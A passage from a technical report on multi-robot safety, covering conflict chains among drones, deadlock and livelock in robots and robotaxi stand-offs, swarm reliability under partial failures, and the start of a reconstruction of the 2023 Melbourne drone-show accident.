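| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

A trial at half the maximum density can therefore be falsely reassuring. Adding 60% more aircraft would bring the density to 80% of the maximum and quadruple the number of secondary conflicts for each original one.

The maximum density also depends on the avoidance rules. When Sunil and colleagues allowed the aircraft to avoid each other only by climbing or descending, the maximum density fell to a third of what it was with horizontal avoidance, because aircraft are packed more closely vertically. Doubling the required horizontal and vertical separation made a conflict between any two aircraft four times as likely. Changing how far ahead the aircraft checked for conflicts had little effect on the maximum density.

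The shape of the curve is more useful for drones than the densities themselves, which come from simulated airliners with perfect knowledge of each other's positions. The formula also assumes that avoidance doesn't change the number of conflicts per mile flown. This was true up to about 40 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, but in denser traffic the simulated aircraft met more conflicts than assumed.

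Other studies are more reassuring. Cone, a NASA researcher, examined avoidance manoeuvres sent to aircraft by data link and found a small probability of secondary conflicts in every arrangement tested. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (Hand, Mao and Feron, 2010) proves that deviations stay within fixed limits for several patterns of crossing traffic if the aircraft resolve conflicts in sequence. These results are compatible with the steep curve because they concern different avoidance methods and traffic patterns. They suggest that a fleet can limit chains of conflicts by having its drones plan manoeuvres in turn, although something then has to set the order.

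An operator can also prevent some conflicts before any drone has to dodge, by limiting the speeds and directions allowed in each part of the airspace. However, Giliam, Ellerbroek and colleagues note in *A Tactical Conflict Resolution Method for UAVs in Geovectored Airspace* that problems arise when drones have to make avoidance manoeuvres within those limits.

Repeated dodging also uses energy. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, simulated electric air taxis crossing a circle 20 nautical miles wide, with 10 to 60 in the air at once. Over 71,767 flight sections, the median extra energy was below 1.5% at every density, and a reserve of about 5% covered the great majority of flights. But a few aircraft in long conflicts with several others used up to 44% more energy. An operator that set its reserve from the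 median would leave those aircraft short of charge in airspace where landing early is probably hardest. The energy model covers only cruising flight and has not been checked against flight tests, so the reserve may need to be larger.

### What a tester should measure

A tester first has to find out whether the robots respond to one another. Drones in a typical light show do not, so a disturbance growing from drone to drone can't explain their collisions. Robots that avoid each other by waiting may stop moving altogether, which needs a separate test.

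For vehicles that travel in line, the main measurement is A, the ratio of each vehicle's speed swing to that of the vehicle ahead. The leader should vary its speed in regular waves, with cycles from about ten seconds to several minutes, and repeat the test at low and high speed. Short tests with two cars can miss slow growth. If a disturbance grows by 1.3% per car, a swing of 2 metres per second grows by less than 0.03 metres per second from one car to the next, which wind or a slight slope could hide. After 20 cars, the swing is 29% larger and much easier to detect.

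Testing long cycles also requires a long road. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle travels 6 km in ten one-minute cycles. At 20 metres per second, Lyu and colleagues typically found growth only in waves with cycles of more than nine minutes, or over 11 km per cycle. A tester has to study waves this long using fleet recordings or a simulation fitted to them. The eight-car test showed that such a simulation can be too optimistic, so the tester should check it against at least one real line of vehicles.

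A ratio slightly above 1 may be acceptable if the lines are short. Suppose no more than ten robots ever follow one another and a disturbance can be allowed to double at most. The ratio can then be as high as 2^(1/10), or about 1.07. The operator has to enforce the limit of ten, for example by spacing out departures from a depot.

For drones, the tester should run the paired simulations at several densities, up to the highest expected in the busiest place, such as above a depot, rather than the city-wide average. Besides the DEP, the useful results are the number of intrusions, the longest chain of manoeuvres and the energy used by the worst-affected drones. The operator can also use traffic from real flights, by simulating the routes its drones were due to fly, once with avoidance and once without, and checking whether the simulated drones turn about as often as the real ones did.

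## Checking whether robots can block one another

Robots that avoid collisions by waiting can end up in a deadlock, all waiting for one another. In a livelock, the robots keep moving but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. In a simulation for *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024), two aeroplanes with the same target circle it endlessly without reaching it. A timer that flags stationary robots will detect a deadlock but not a livelock.

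### Four conditions for a deadlock

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) gave the classic analysis of deadlock among computer programs that compete for shared resources. A deadlock needs four conditions at once, so removing any one prevents it, and all four have equivalents on the road.

| Condition | On the road | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two cars cannot occupy the same piece of road | Nothing at street level, though drones can use different heights |
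| Hold and wait | A car stands in a junction while waiting for space beyond it | Entering a junction only when the exit is clear |
| No preemption | A car keeps its space until it drives away | Reversing, or someone moving the car |
| Circular wait | Each car waits for space that the next one occupies, and the last waits for the first | One-way streets, or an agreed order |

An analyst can find a circular wait by drawing a wait-for graph, which has a point for each robot and an arrow from each waiting robot to the one blocking it. If each waiting robot waits for only one other, a closed loop of arrows means deadlock.

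A chain of waiting robots that doesn't loop back on itself is only a queue. In November 2026, 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco (Herger, 2026, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*). The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and the cars would not cross a double solid line to pass it. The van wasn't waiting for any of the cars, so moving it would have let them all go.

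### Four cars at a four-way stop

Suppose four driverless cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment, and each gives way to the car on its right. Every car has another on its right, so all four wait. If one arm of the junction were empty, the car with that arm on its right could go first, and the rest could follow in turn. The cars compete for priority, not for space. Each has priority over the car on its left but cannot use it while waiting for the car on its right.

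A random delay can break the tie. Each car waits for a time chosen at random between 0 and T seconds, then goes if no other car has started. If two cars start within δ seconds of each other, too close together for either to react, both brake and all the cars try again. With n cars, the chance that the first one gets away cleanly is

(1 − δ/T)^n

With four cars, δ = 0.5 and T = 5, the chance of success is 66%, and the first car starts after one second on average. The chance of three failed attempts in a row is 4%. Cutting T to two seconds reduces the average delay to 0.4 seconds, but the chance of success falls to 32%.

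The delays must also be independent. If cars with the same software seed their random-number generators from the same clock reading, they will draw the same delay and tie every time. Adding each car's serial number to the seed prevents this.

Priority numbers break the tie immediately, since the car with the lowest number goes first. But the cars need a way to learn one another's numbers, and a car with a high number could wait a long time at a busy junction. Letting cars go in order of arrival and using the numbers only for ties prevents most of these long waits. Human drivers have no numbers, so the cars need another rule for mixed traffic.

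A coordinator, such as a computer at the junction, can choose the crossing order that delays traffic least. But the cars then share a new component, so they need a fallback for when it fails. If the fallback is to give way to the right, the original deadlock can return.

*LiveNet* (2024) reviews several tie-breakers for robots, including right-of-way rules, first-come-first-served reservations and auctions. It finds that they make robots deviate more than necessary and often work poorly when other robots may not cooperate. Lack of cooperation is a particular concern on public roads, where an operator controls only some of the vehicles.

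### Collision-free controllers that freeze

Some controllers come with a proof that the robots will never collide, but that doesn't guarantee that they will reach their goals. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed a common type based on control barrier functions. Each robot has a preferred velocity, pointing straight at its goal. At every moment, the controller picks the velocity closest to it that satisfies a safety constraint. If two robots are a distance D apart and must stay at least D_s apart, the constraint limits how fast each may approach the other:

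approach speed ≤ γ × (D² − D_s²) / (4D)

A larger γ lets the robots approach each other faster. With γ = 1 per second and D_s = 1 metre, each robot may approach at 0.67 metres per second when they are three metres apart and at 0.38 metres per second when they are two metres apart. At one metre, neither may move closer.

Now suppose the robots meet head-on, each with its goal beyond the other. Both slow down as they approach and stop a distance D_s apart. Standing still satisfies the constraint, but moving straight towards the goal would violate it. A sideways step is also allowed, but the controller never chooses one because it would be further from the preferred velocity than standing still. Grover and colleagues proved that this happens however strongly each robot steers towards its goal, so making one robot steer more strongly doesn't prevent the blockage.

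For two robots, an exact deadlock requires perfect alignment, which has zero probability if the starting positions are random. In experiments with small wheeled robots, sensor noise made this alignment so hard to achieve that Grover and colleagues had to start the pair in the deadlocked position. Three robots, however, froze after starting at the corners of a triangle and heading across the middle, and someone had to intervene. The number of arrangements in which every robot is stuck also grows quickly, from one with two robots to four with three and 18 with four.

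Near-deadlocks are likely to be more common than deadlocks. Two robots that are slightly out of line will eventually slide past each other, but if their sideways offset doubles every three seconds, it takes about 30 seconds to grow from a millimetre to a metre. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* likewise finds that temporary blocking is more common than deadlock among aircraft, and that resolving the blocking also eliminates the deadlocks.

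Grover and colleagues decided against using a small nudge to get deadlocked robots moving, because the same controller could bring the deadlock back and the nudge could be unsafe. In their method, robots that have stopped short of their goals circle each other at a distance of exactly D_s until they have swapped places, then drive on. The researchers proved that the robots then reach their goals without falling back into deadlock, and tested the method on real robots.

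Circling takes a lot of room. Two five-metre cars standing nose to nose would need a circle more than ten metres across, and cars cannot move sideways. The method therefore suits small robots on an open floor better than cars between two rows of parked vehicles.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) tries to prevent the deadlock instead. It couples the robots' safety constraints and derives conditions under which no deadlocked state exists. The price is extra spacing, because the controller may sometimes have to relax its constraint by up to an amount δ_m. To keep the robots at least d apart, the designer has to set a larger distance d₀ in the controller, such that

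d₀² − d² ≥ δ_m / γ

If d is 2 metres and δ_m / γ is 2.25 square metres, d₀ has to be at least 2.5 metres.

At a narrow gap, robots also have to settle early which one goes first. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) proves that when two robots approach a gap symmetrically, one may have to change its speed by a factor of at least two. For example, if both are ten metres from the gap and need another ten metres to clear it, one has to travel 20 metres while the other travels ten. A robot already at full speed can't go any faster, so the other has to slow down well before the gap.

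### Stand-offs on the street

In 2024, Waymo cars kept San Francisco residents awake by honking at one another in a car park. The honking began on 28 July and continued after at least two software updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) reports that Waymo confirmed its cars sometimes honked in its car parks and announced a fix. Futurism's *Incessant Honking* describes footage in which cars try to get past others pulling into and out of spaces, and all of them slow to a crawl.

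Waymo's cars honked when another Waymo came too close, according to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024). A honk can alert a careless human driver, but in a car park full of identical cars, every close pass can trigger a honk. The cars slowed down but don't seem to have become permanently stuck, so this was at most a mild livelock.

Newser also carries a photograph of two Waymo cars that stopped face to face in February 2023 and then drove past each other. Encounters that resolve this easily seldom make the news, so viral videos can't show how often driverless cars get stuck.

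On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco and kept residents from driving out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two of them appeared to have hit each other and that the third, coming the other way, had stopped. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* adds that the third car couldn't get through. If the first two had stopped because of a collision, this was a queue behind a crash rather than a deadlock, although both headlines call it a "standoff".

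A stand-off in Austin in October 2026 looks more like a true deadlock. A Waymo car, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Amazon's Zoox met on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed and advanced several times without ending the stand-off, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) also identifies the three companies and links to a video by pedestrians.

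凤凰网 blames the lack of any way for different companies' cars to negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but a video cannot show why each car moved as it did. The Cybercab's shuffling was close to a livelock. Because the car kept moving, the incident might not count under a rule like California's, which covers stops of two minutes or more.

In November, Alvarez (2026) reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that another stand-off in the city began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos.

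Meetings between robotaxis will increase faster than their share of traffic. If robotaxis make up 5% of traffic and mix at random, one head-on meeting in 400 is between two robotaxis. At 20%, it is one in 25. If three companies have fleets of equal size, two-thirds of those meetings are between cars from different companies.

### Clearing cars in the right order

Images from the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has experienced this himself. He argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing cars in a particular order, or several at once, and that this is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

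For example, suppose car A meets car B on a narrow street, and cars C and D then pull up behind B. A can't reverse because another vehicle is behind it, and the only wide stretch of road is behind D. The cars have to clear in the order D, C, B, A, but they asked for help in the order A, B, C, D. An assistant who answers the requests in the order they arrived frees only D. If the others ask again in the same order, the next round frees only C. Clearing all four cars this way takes ten answers instead of four, and clearing ten cars would take 55 instead of ten.

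An operator could use its cars' live positions to draw the wait-for graph and start by moving the cars that have room. If the arrows form a closed loop, no car in the loop can go forward first, so the assistant has to find one that can reverse. The graph would also need to include the human-driven cars in the jam, which the assistant would have to identify from the robotaxis' cameras.

It is unclear how much the order mattered in the blackout. After nearly all the stops, the car drove on by itself, although some cars may have waited a long time for a neighbour to move. Smith also speculates about other causes, such as cars rejecting the assistants' advice or a poor system for sorting requests.

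### What to test

A test with one driverless car among simulated human drivers can miss deadlocks, because the simulated drivers may go first. In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead tested several copies of the same driving software together in a simulator. Their program adjusted routes and start times so that the cars reached the same piece of road at the same moment. It recorded a deadlock when cars that had stood still for five seconds formed a closed loop in the wait-for graph.

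The targeted search found far more apparent deadlocks than the alternatives. For Roach, a research driving system, it found an average of 65 across four road layouts, compared with eight for random scenarios. Reviewers who watched the recordings confirmed 46. For OpenCDA, whose cars communicate, it found 123, compared with 53 for the best alternative, but reviewers confirmed only 48. Communication therefore did not prevent deadlocks, though the confirmed counts for the two systems are too close to show that it made them more common.

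A simple timer for stuck cars gave more false alarms than the wait-for graph. Reviewers confirmed 46% of the timer's detections for Roach and 20% for OpenCDA, compared with 68% and 40% of the graph's. Five seconds is short, so some of the confirmed deadlocks might have resolved themselves. Both systems are research software and received perfect information about their surroundings, so the counts don't apply to commercial robotaxis. An operator could still use the same search on its own software.

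Tests of symmetric encounters should use two, three and four cars, arriving first at exactly the same time and then a few tenths of a second apart, because near-ties can also cause long delays. The tester should repeat these runs with any radio link or coordinator switched off. The tester should measure each car's progress towards its destination, since a livelocked car can keep moving without getting any closer to it.

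Tests for narrow streets should include queues meeting head-on, cars parked on both sides, and robots that cannot reverse because another vehicle is behind them. According to *FASTFUNNELS* (2026), many multi-robot systems are slow in narrow spaces because they deadlock while trying to preserve safety. A controller that works well in open space may therefore do badly in a narrow street.

Depots deserve attention because almost every vehicle there is a robot. Four robotaxis routinely reach a junction together in a depot, but seldom do on city streets. The tester should simulate the whole fleet returning at once, as it might before a storm, with the depot nearly full, and run the simulation until every car has parked.

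Meetings between different operators' vehicles are the hardest to test, because no company can run its competitors' software. A regulator could have the cars meet on a narrow lane on a closed track. The companies could also agree on a rule, such as that the car closer to a passing place reverses. The test should then check that both cars identify the same one as closer, since otherwise both or neither might reverse.

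## Calculating how many faulty members a swarm can carry

The robots in a deadlock all work, but in a swarm that runs for hours, some robots will also break down. Spare robots don't always make up for this, because many swarm tasks need several robots at once and a broken robot can hold back the healthy ones. Researchers have often assumed that breakdowns matter little because a swarm has robots to spare. If each of ten robots has a 19% chance of failing during a mission, and they fail independently, all ten fail about once in 16 million missions. This figure seems to support the assumption, but it is the swarm's failure rate only if one running robot is enough for the swarm to work.

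### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the assumption with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. The robots followed three rules:

- A robot turns away from anything that comes too close.
- A robot that hasn't had to turn away for 2.5 seconds heads for the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from the infrared flashes of its neighbours.
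- A robot in the beacon's light keeps slightly further from its neighbours than a robot in shadow.

Each robot's sensor detects only whether the beacon's light reaches it, not where the beacon is. The robots at the front are lit and shade those behind them. Lit and shaded robots keep different distances from their neighbours, and this difference makes the whole group drift towards the beacon. The drift is emergent, and the experimenters found that it takes at least five robots.

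The analysis covers three types of failure. In a complete failure, such as a loss of power, the robot becomes an obstacle that the others avoid. If just its infrared sensors fail, the robot may wander off and get lost. If just its motors fail, it stays where it is but keeps flashing.

The swarm recovers from a complete failure or a motor failure by leaving the broken robot behind. Bjerknes and Winfield call the time this takes the "self-repair time" and measured it in ten runs for each case. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to pass a failed robot that didn't slow it down.

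| Failure | Mean self-repair time | Delay compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | none |
| One complete failure | 387 s | 59 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s | 125 s |
| One motor failure | 879 s | 551 s |
| Two motor failures | 1,279 s | 951 s, and only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

The delay from one dead robot is small enough to be due to chance, given how much the runs varied. The delay from one motor failure is about nine times as long, which is too long to attribute to chance.

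A half-working robot does more harm than a dead one because its neighbours still treat it as a member of the swarm. A dead robot stops flashing, so the others steer round it. A robot with failed motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours include it when they estimate the centre of the swarm, and they keep turning back towards it. The rule that normally keeps the swarm together therefore holds it in place. The swarm escapes only if its drift towards the beacon overcomes this pull, and even then some healthy robots may stay behind. In the runs with two motor failures where the swarm reached the beacon, up to three healthy robots stayed with the broken ones.

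### The k-out-of-N model

Reliability engineers use the k-out-of-N model for a system that works as long as at least k of its N parts work. If robots fail independently at a constant rate, the chance that one robot is still working after time t is

r = e^(−t / MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. The chance that at least k of N robots are still working is

R = sum over i from k to N of C(N, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(N − i)

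C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. Bjerknes and Winfield had no failure records for their own robots, so they used an MTBF of eight hours from Carlson and Murphy's two-year study of 13 robots. With N = 10 and k = 5, R is above 0.99 after 100 minutes, then falls to 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300.

This version of the model accounts for the loss of working robots but not for anchoring, so Bjerknes and Winfield changed both k and t to include it. A swarm of ten robots always recovered from one motor failure but broke down in four of ten runs with two, so they set k at 90% of N. For t they used the self-repair time, reasoning that the swarm is at risk if too many robots fail before it has escaped the first failed robot.

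The self-repair time grows with the size of the swarm for two reasons. The diameter of a round swarm grows with √N, so the robots have further to go to leave a failed one behind. The swarm's speed also falls in proportion to 1/√N. On average the swarm has to move half its diameter, so

self-repair time = (diameter / 2) / speed = S × N

Ten robots took 879 seconds, which gives S = 87.9 seconds per robot.

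For N = 10, t is 879 seconds and r = e^(−879 / 28,800) = 0.970. The chance that all ten robots keep working for that long is 0.737, and the chance that exactly nine do is 0.228, so R is about 0.97. For N = 40, t is 3,516 seconds, or 59 minutes, and r falls to 0.885. The swarm can tolerate four failures, but the expected number is 4.6, and R is only about 0.51.

| Robots | Self-repair time | Failures tolerated | Failures expected (MTBF 8 h) | R (MTBF 8 h) | R (MTBF 24 h) |
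|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 10 | 26 | almost 0 | 0.63 |

Adding robots makes this swarm less reliable. Ten times as many robots can tolerate ten times as many failures, but they also have ten times as many robots to fail and need ten times as long to recover. The expected number of failures therefore grows roughly with N², and it overtakes the tolerated number at about

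N = f × MTBF / S

where f is the share of robots that may fail, here 0.1. With an MTBF of eight hours, this gives 33 robots. Tripling the MTBF triples the limit.

R is the chance of getting through one self-repair time, which for ten robots is about 15 minutes. A two-hour mission contains eight such periods, so the chance of completing it is only about 0.75.

### How far to trust the numbers

The largest assumption is that rules measured with ten robots hold for 40 or 100. Bjerknes and Winfield say that the 90% threshold may not apply to larger swarms, for which they had no failure data. They also assume that a swarm stays round as it grows. A stretched swarm might take longer to pass a failed robot at the front, and several failed robots close together might hold the others back more than the same number spread out.

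Even for ten robots, the measurements are imprecise. Ten recoveries in ten runs are compatible with a breakdown rate of up to 26%, by the formula used earlier for blackouts. The self-repair times after one motor failure had a standard deviation of 417 seconds, so the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 615 to 1,143 seconds. For 40 robots, a mean of 615 seconds gives an R of 0.77, and a mean of 1,143 seconds gives 0.28.

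Two other assumptions bias the model in opposite directions. Treating every failure as a motor failure that leaves the robot flashing is too pessimistic. If only a third of failures were of this kind, their MTBF would be 24 hours, and the last column of the table would be the better guide. Using the self-repair time for a single failure even when the model allows for four is too optimistic, because the swarm took longer to escape two motor failures than one.

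The formula also assumes that robots fail independently. A bad batch of motors or a patch of mud could stop several robots at once, and the formula would then overestimate R.

The exact limit of 33 robots is therefore weak evidence about any other swarm. The argument behind it is a better guide, because it depends only on larger swarms having more failures and taking longer to recover from each one. Where both are true, a swarm has a maximum useful size.

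### Listing what can fail

An earlier analysis, *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005), reached a more favourable conclusion. It used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method for listing each way a part can fail and working out how each failure would affect the whole system. The robots used radio instead of infrared to stay together. The analysis covered six failures and five group behaviours: staying together, keeping a radio network connected, moving to a beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon.

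| What fails in a robot | Worst effect on the swarm | Behaviours affected |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | The robot anchors the swarm | 3 seriously |
| Radio | The robot gets lost and wanders about | 5 slightly |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the target | 2 slightly |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none | None |
| Control system | The robot anchors the swarm or gets lost | 3 seriously, 2 slightly |
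| Everything | The robot becomes an obstacle | None |

Of the 30 combinations, six are serious, nine are minor and 15 have no effect. Winfield and Nembrini conclude that robot swarms can rightly be called robust, but warn that designers must guard against partial failures.

A count of combinations is a poor measure of risk, however, because some failures are far more common than others. Bjerknes and Winfield expect the motor drive to be the least reliable part of such a robot, and its failure seriously affects all three behaviours that require the swarm to move. The earlier analysis also covers only a small number of failed robots, conservatively under 5% of the swarm. In a swarm of 40 that means one robot, whereas the later model predicts that four or five will fail within an hour.

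*Safety in Numbers* also contains a simple reliability model that favours small swarms. It treats the swarm as failed if any robot becomes an anchor or if all the robots die:

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

Here p₁ is the chance that a robot's motors fail and p₆ is the chance that it fails completely. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best size is three or four robots, and with 100 robots R falls to 0.90. The model overstates the effect of anchors, since the ten e-pucks always escaped from a single one. It also leaves out the minimum number of robots that the task needs. Winfield and Nembrini themselves advise caution about the result.

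The method is still the right place to start, because a robot's most serious failure can be the one that affects the swarm least. An analyst who ranked failures by damage to the robot would put complete loss of power first and might never test a robot that has lost only its motors.

### Tasks in which failures cost little

Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, which needs several robots at once, from parallel work, which one robot could do alone but several would finish sooner. In parallel work k is 1, and a failure usually costs only the output of the failed robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that one robot in a fleet of 96 real robots lost the link to a motion sensor in its base while the fleet was collecting training data. The robot was back at work 13 minutes later, and the others kept working throughout.

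Even in parallel work, many simple robots aren't always better than one good one. In *Split over n resource sharing problem*, Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026) simulated robots covering an area, with a fixed total size divided among the group. They assumed that a single large robot never fails and that smaller robots fail more often the smaller they are. A group of 1,000 stayed ahead of the single robot when each member lasted about 150 time steps on average, but when members lasted only about 20, the single robot overtook groups of every size. The first assumption favours the large robot, so a fair comparison for a real purchase needs measured failure rates for both designs.

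The surroundings can matter as much as the task. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated swarms of robots that fetched items from one side of an arena to the other. In an open arena where each robot knew its own position, the healthy robots in a swarm of ten collected as much as before when the other six had motor faults. When the robots had to pass through corridors and work out their positions through a chain of neighbours, faults in two of the ten cut the number of items a typical healthy robot collected from four to none. Broken robots blocked the corridors, and other robots lost their connection to the chain. A swarm of 20 with four faulty robots showed no such drop under the same conditions, so in this case extra members did help.

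Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, also report good results with a learned controller. After some robots failed, the rest kept fetching food, though at a lower rate, regained their formation and kept a chain of radio links connected. The failed robots became unavailable, so these tests show tolerance to missing robots but did not cover robots that stay active and mislead their neighbours.

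### Detecting faults and predicting them

One remedy for an anchor is to make the robot stop flashing. If every robot with failed motors did this, S would fall from 87.9 to about 38.7 seconds per robot, the value for a complete failure. With the same 10% tolerance and eight-hour MTBF, R for 40 robots would rise from 0.51 to 0.94. But a robot may not notice that its wheels have stopped responding to commands, so its neighbours may have to detect the fault.

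A moving robot with only a camera struggles to tell which neighbours have stopped, because its own motion makes a stationary neighbour appear to move. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) borrows a solution from locusts, which march in short bursts. Each simulated robot pauses for about 0.6 seconds, watches its neighbours and marks as faulty any that don't move. It then moves for one to two seconds before pausing again. With eight of 40 robots stuck, the healthy ones could still line up and travel together, which they failed to do without the pauses.

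The pauses make a healthy swarm slower, and two robots that pause together can mistake each other for faulty. Even with no faults, a robot misjudged an average of 1.7 neighbours in each cycle. When robots always avoided the suspects, the swarm split into groups heading in different directions. The swarm did better when each robot treated a suspect as faulty only half the time, at random. The method also worked when the faulty robots moved at 30% of normal speed instead of stopping, but only after the researchers had tuned the detection thresholds to that fault.

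Faults that come and go are harder still to handle. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) simulated 200 robots that kept formation using position data passed down from a leader. Each robot had a 10% chance of a fault every second, and without protection almost none were still in formation after 25 seconds. With protection, each robot also received the data by a second route, compared the two copies, and switched routes if they disagreed. Nearly all the robots held formation until the fault probability rose to 35% for 20 seconds, when about half were lost.

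The detector performed worst when faults were rare. With one faulty source and a fault probability of 1%, it caught about 20% of the faults, compared with about 90% when faults were very frequent. Faults would be rare in a well-maintained swarm, so a high detection rate from a stress test may not apply to it. The simulation also assumed that the leader never fails.

Many faults develop gradually, as dirt builds up on a motor or sensor, so a swarm has time to act before a robot stops. O'Keeffe compared sending a worn robot back to base for maintenance with shutting it down where it stood and sending a replacement from base. He detected wear using the method from *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024), which looks for robots that behave differently from the others. The method needs at least five robots to be reliable, and it may miss wear that affects all of them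 equally.

Robots that returned to base when flagged as faulty collected between 64% and 950% more items than robots that shut down on the spot, except in a five-robot swarm that was too small for its task. Much of that gain came from the detector flagging robots early, which gives a robot time to drive home but makes one that shuts down on the spot lose work it could still have done. When O'Keeffe compared the same results with shutdowns at the best possible moment, returning to base ranged from 16% worse to 50% better, excluding the five-robot swarm. Returning to base also saves the robot for reuse.

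Shutting robots down also creates a problem that Bjerknes and Winfield's model leaves out. Healthy robots spend longer near a stopped one because they have to steer round it, so they are more likely to fail there too, which makes the obstacle larger. In corridors, these clusters could stop the work completely. Recalling a robot worked best when its motors or sensors had fallen to between 60% and 80% of full condition. Earlier recalls interrupted too much work, and later ones left some robots struggling to get back.

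A simpler method is to monitor each robot's progress on its task and reassign the task to another if the robot falls behind. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses this method, which works with different kinds of robots because it doesn't require identifying which part has failed. Its tests don't include simultaneous faults in several robots, which matter most for a collective failure.

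### Finding the limit for another swarm

An analyst can work out a similar limit for another swarm in six steps.

1. Find k by removing healthy robots until the group no longer does its task. If one robot can do the task alone, k is 1, but broken robots may still block the others.
2. Find the worst partial failure. List each part that can fail and each group behaviour, then cause the failures on purpose in tests. Include robots that stop but keep signalling, move slowly, or send wrong data now and then. Robots that mislead on purpose need a separate analysis.
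3. Find how many such failures the group can tolerate at once, as a share f of its members. In the beacon experiment, this limit was much stricter than k, because two anchors could defeat a swarm that still had eight working robots.
4. Measure the recovery time at several group sizes, including one close to the intended size. Two sizes can't show whether the time rises in a straight line, so the analyst needs at least three.
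5. Measure how often the worst failure occurs in the robots that will be used, under working conditions. An MTBF for all failures combined is a cautious substitute.
6. Compare the expected number of failures during one recovery with the number the group can tolerate. If recovery time grows in proportion to N, the two are equal at about f × MTBF / S. A swarm of that size will often break down, so the real one should be much smaller. In the eight-hour example, R was 0.89 at about 60% of the limit.

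If the planned swarm is too large, the operator can use more reliable robots, detect faults sooner or divide the swarm. A single swarm of 40 e-pucks has a 51% chance of getting through the same 59 minutes, while four separate groups of ten would each have about an 87% chance. A breakdown would then stop ten robots instead of 40. The groups would have to stay far enough apart not to see one another's flashes, or they would merge back into one swarm.

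## Reconstructing a swarm accident in Melbourne and Orlando

Analysts of a real accident have to work backwards from whatever recordings survive, because they can't rerun it like a laboratory test in which a robot's motors are disabled on purpose. Official investigations of two drone shows, each planned with 500 drones, are detailed enough to show how to do this. In Melbourne, 427 drones went into the harbour on 14 July 2023. In Orlando, several dozen fell on 21 December 2024, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

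### Putting the records on one clock

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report on the Melbourne accident, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, in July 2025. The report draws on a screen recording from the control computer that included the crew's voices. The investigators also had footage from six cameras around the harbour, flight logs, weather data and interviews.

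Each source has gaps. The screen recording doesn't show where the drones were as they moved out over the water, because another window covered the map. The flight logs come only from drones that stayed dry, at most 73 of the 500, so they may understate how badly the others fared. Damoda, the manufacturer, analysed those logs and had an interest in the result. The camera footage is a useful check because it came from neither Damoda nor the operator.

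The next step is to put every entry on a single clock, which exposes contradictions. One passage in the report implies that 85 drones were showing errors at 18:30:35, 20 seconds after the launch command. Another puts the number at 45 at about 18:30:40, and the copilot counted more than 50 at 18:30:42. The numbers agree if the 20 seconds began at take-off, which followed a ten-second countdown, so the table assumes that. Its last column is a judgement about what might have stopped the accident at each point, not a finding by the ATSB.

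| Time | Event | Possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 18:17 | Last wind reading, 7 m/s at ground level; the drones' limit is 8 | Test flight by one drone at show height |
| 18:30:15 | Pilot commands the launch | Firm wind limit that cancels the show |
| About 18:30:35 | Wind on the screen reaches 8 m/s | Alert |
| 18:30:42 | Copilot counts more than 50 drones out of position | Automatic stop when too many drones are out of position |
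| 18:31:11 | Drones start moving towards the show area | Move only after the pilot confirms |
| 18:31:33 | Pilot sees upper drones falling into lower ones | None that saves every drone |
| 18:31:43 | Order to hold position fails because the pilot has selected no drones | One button that holds the whole swarm |
| 18:31:48 | Second order reaches all connected drones | None; the wind is too strong to hold |
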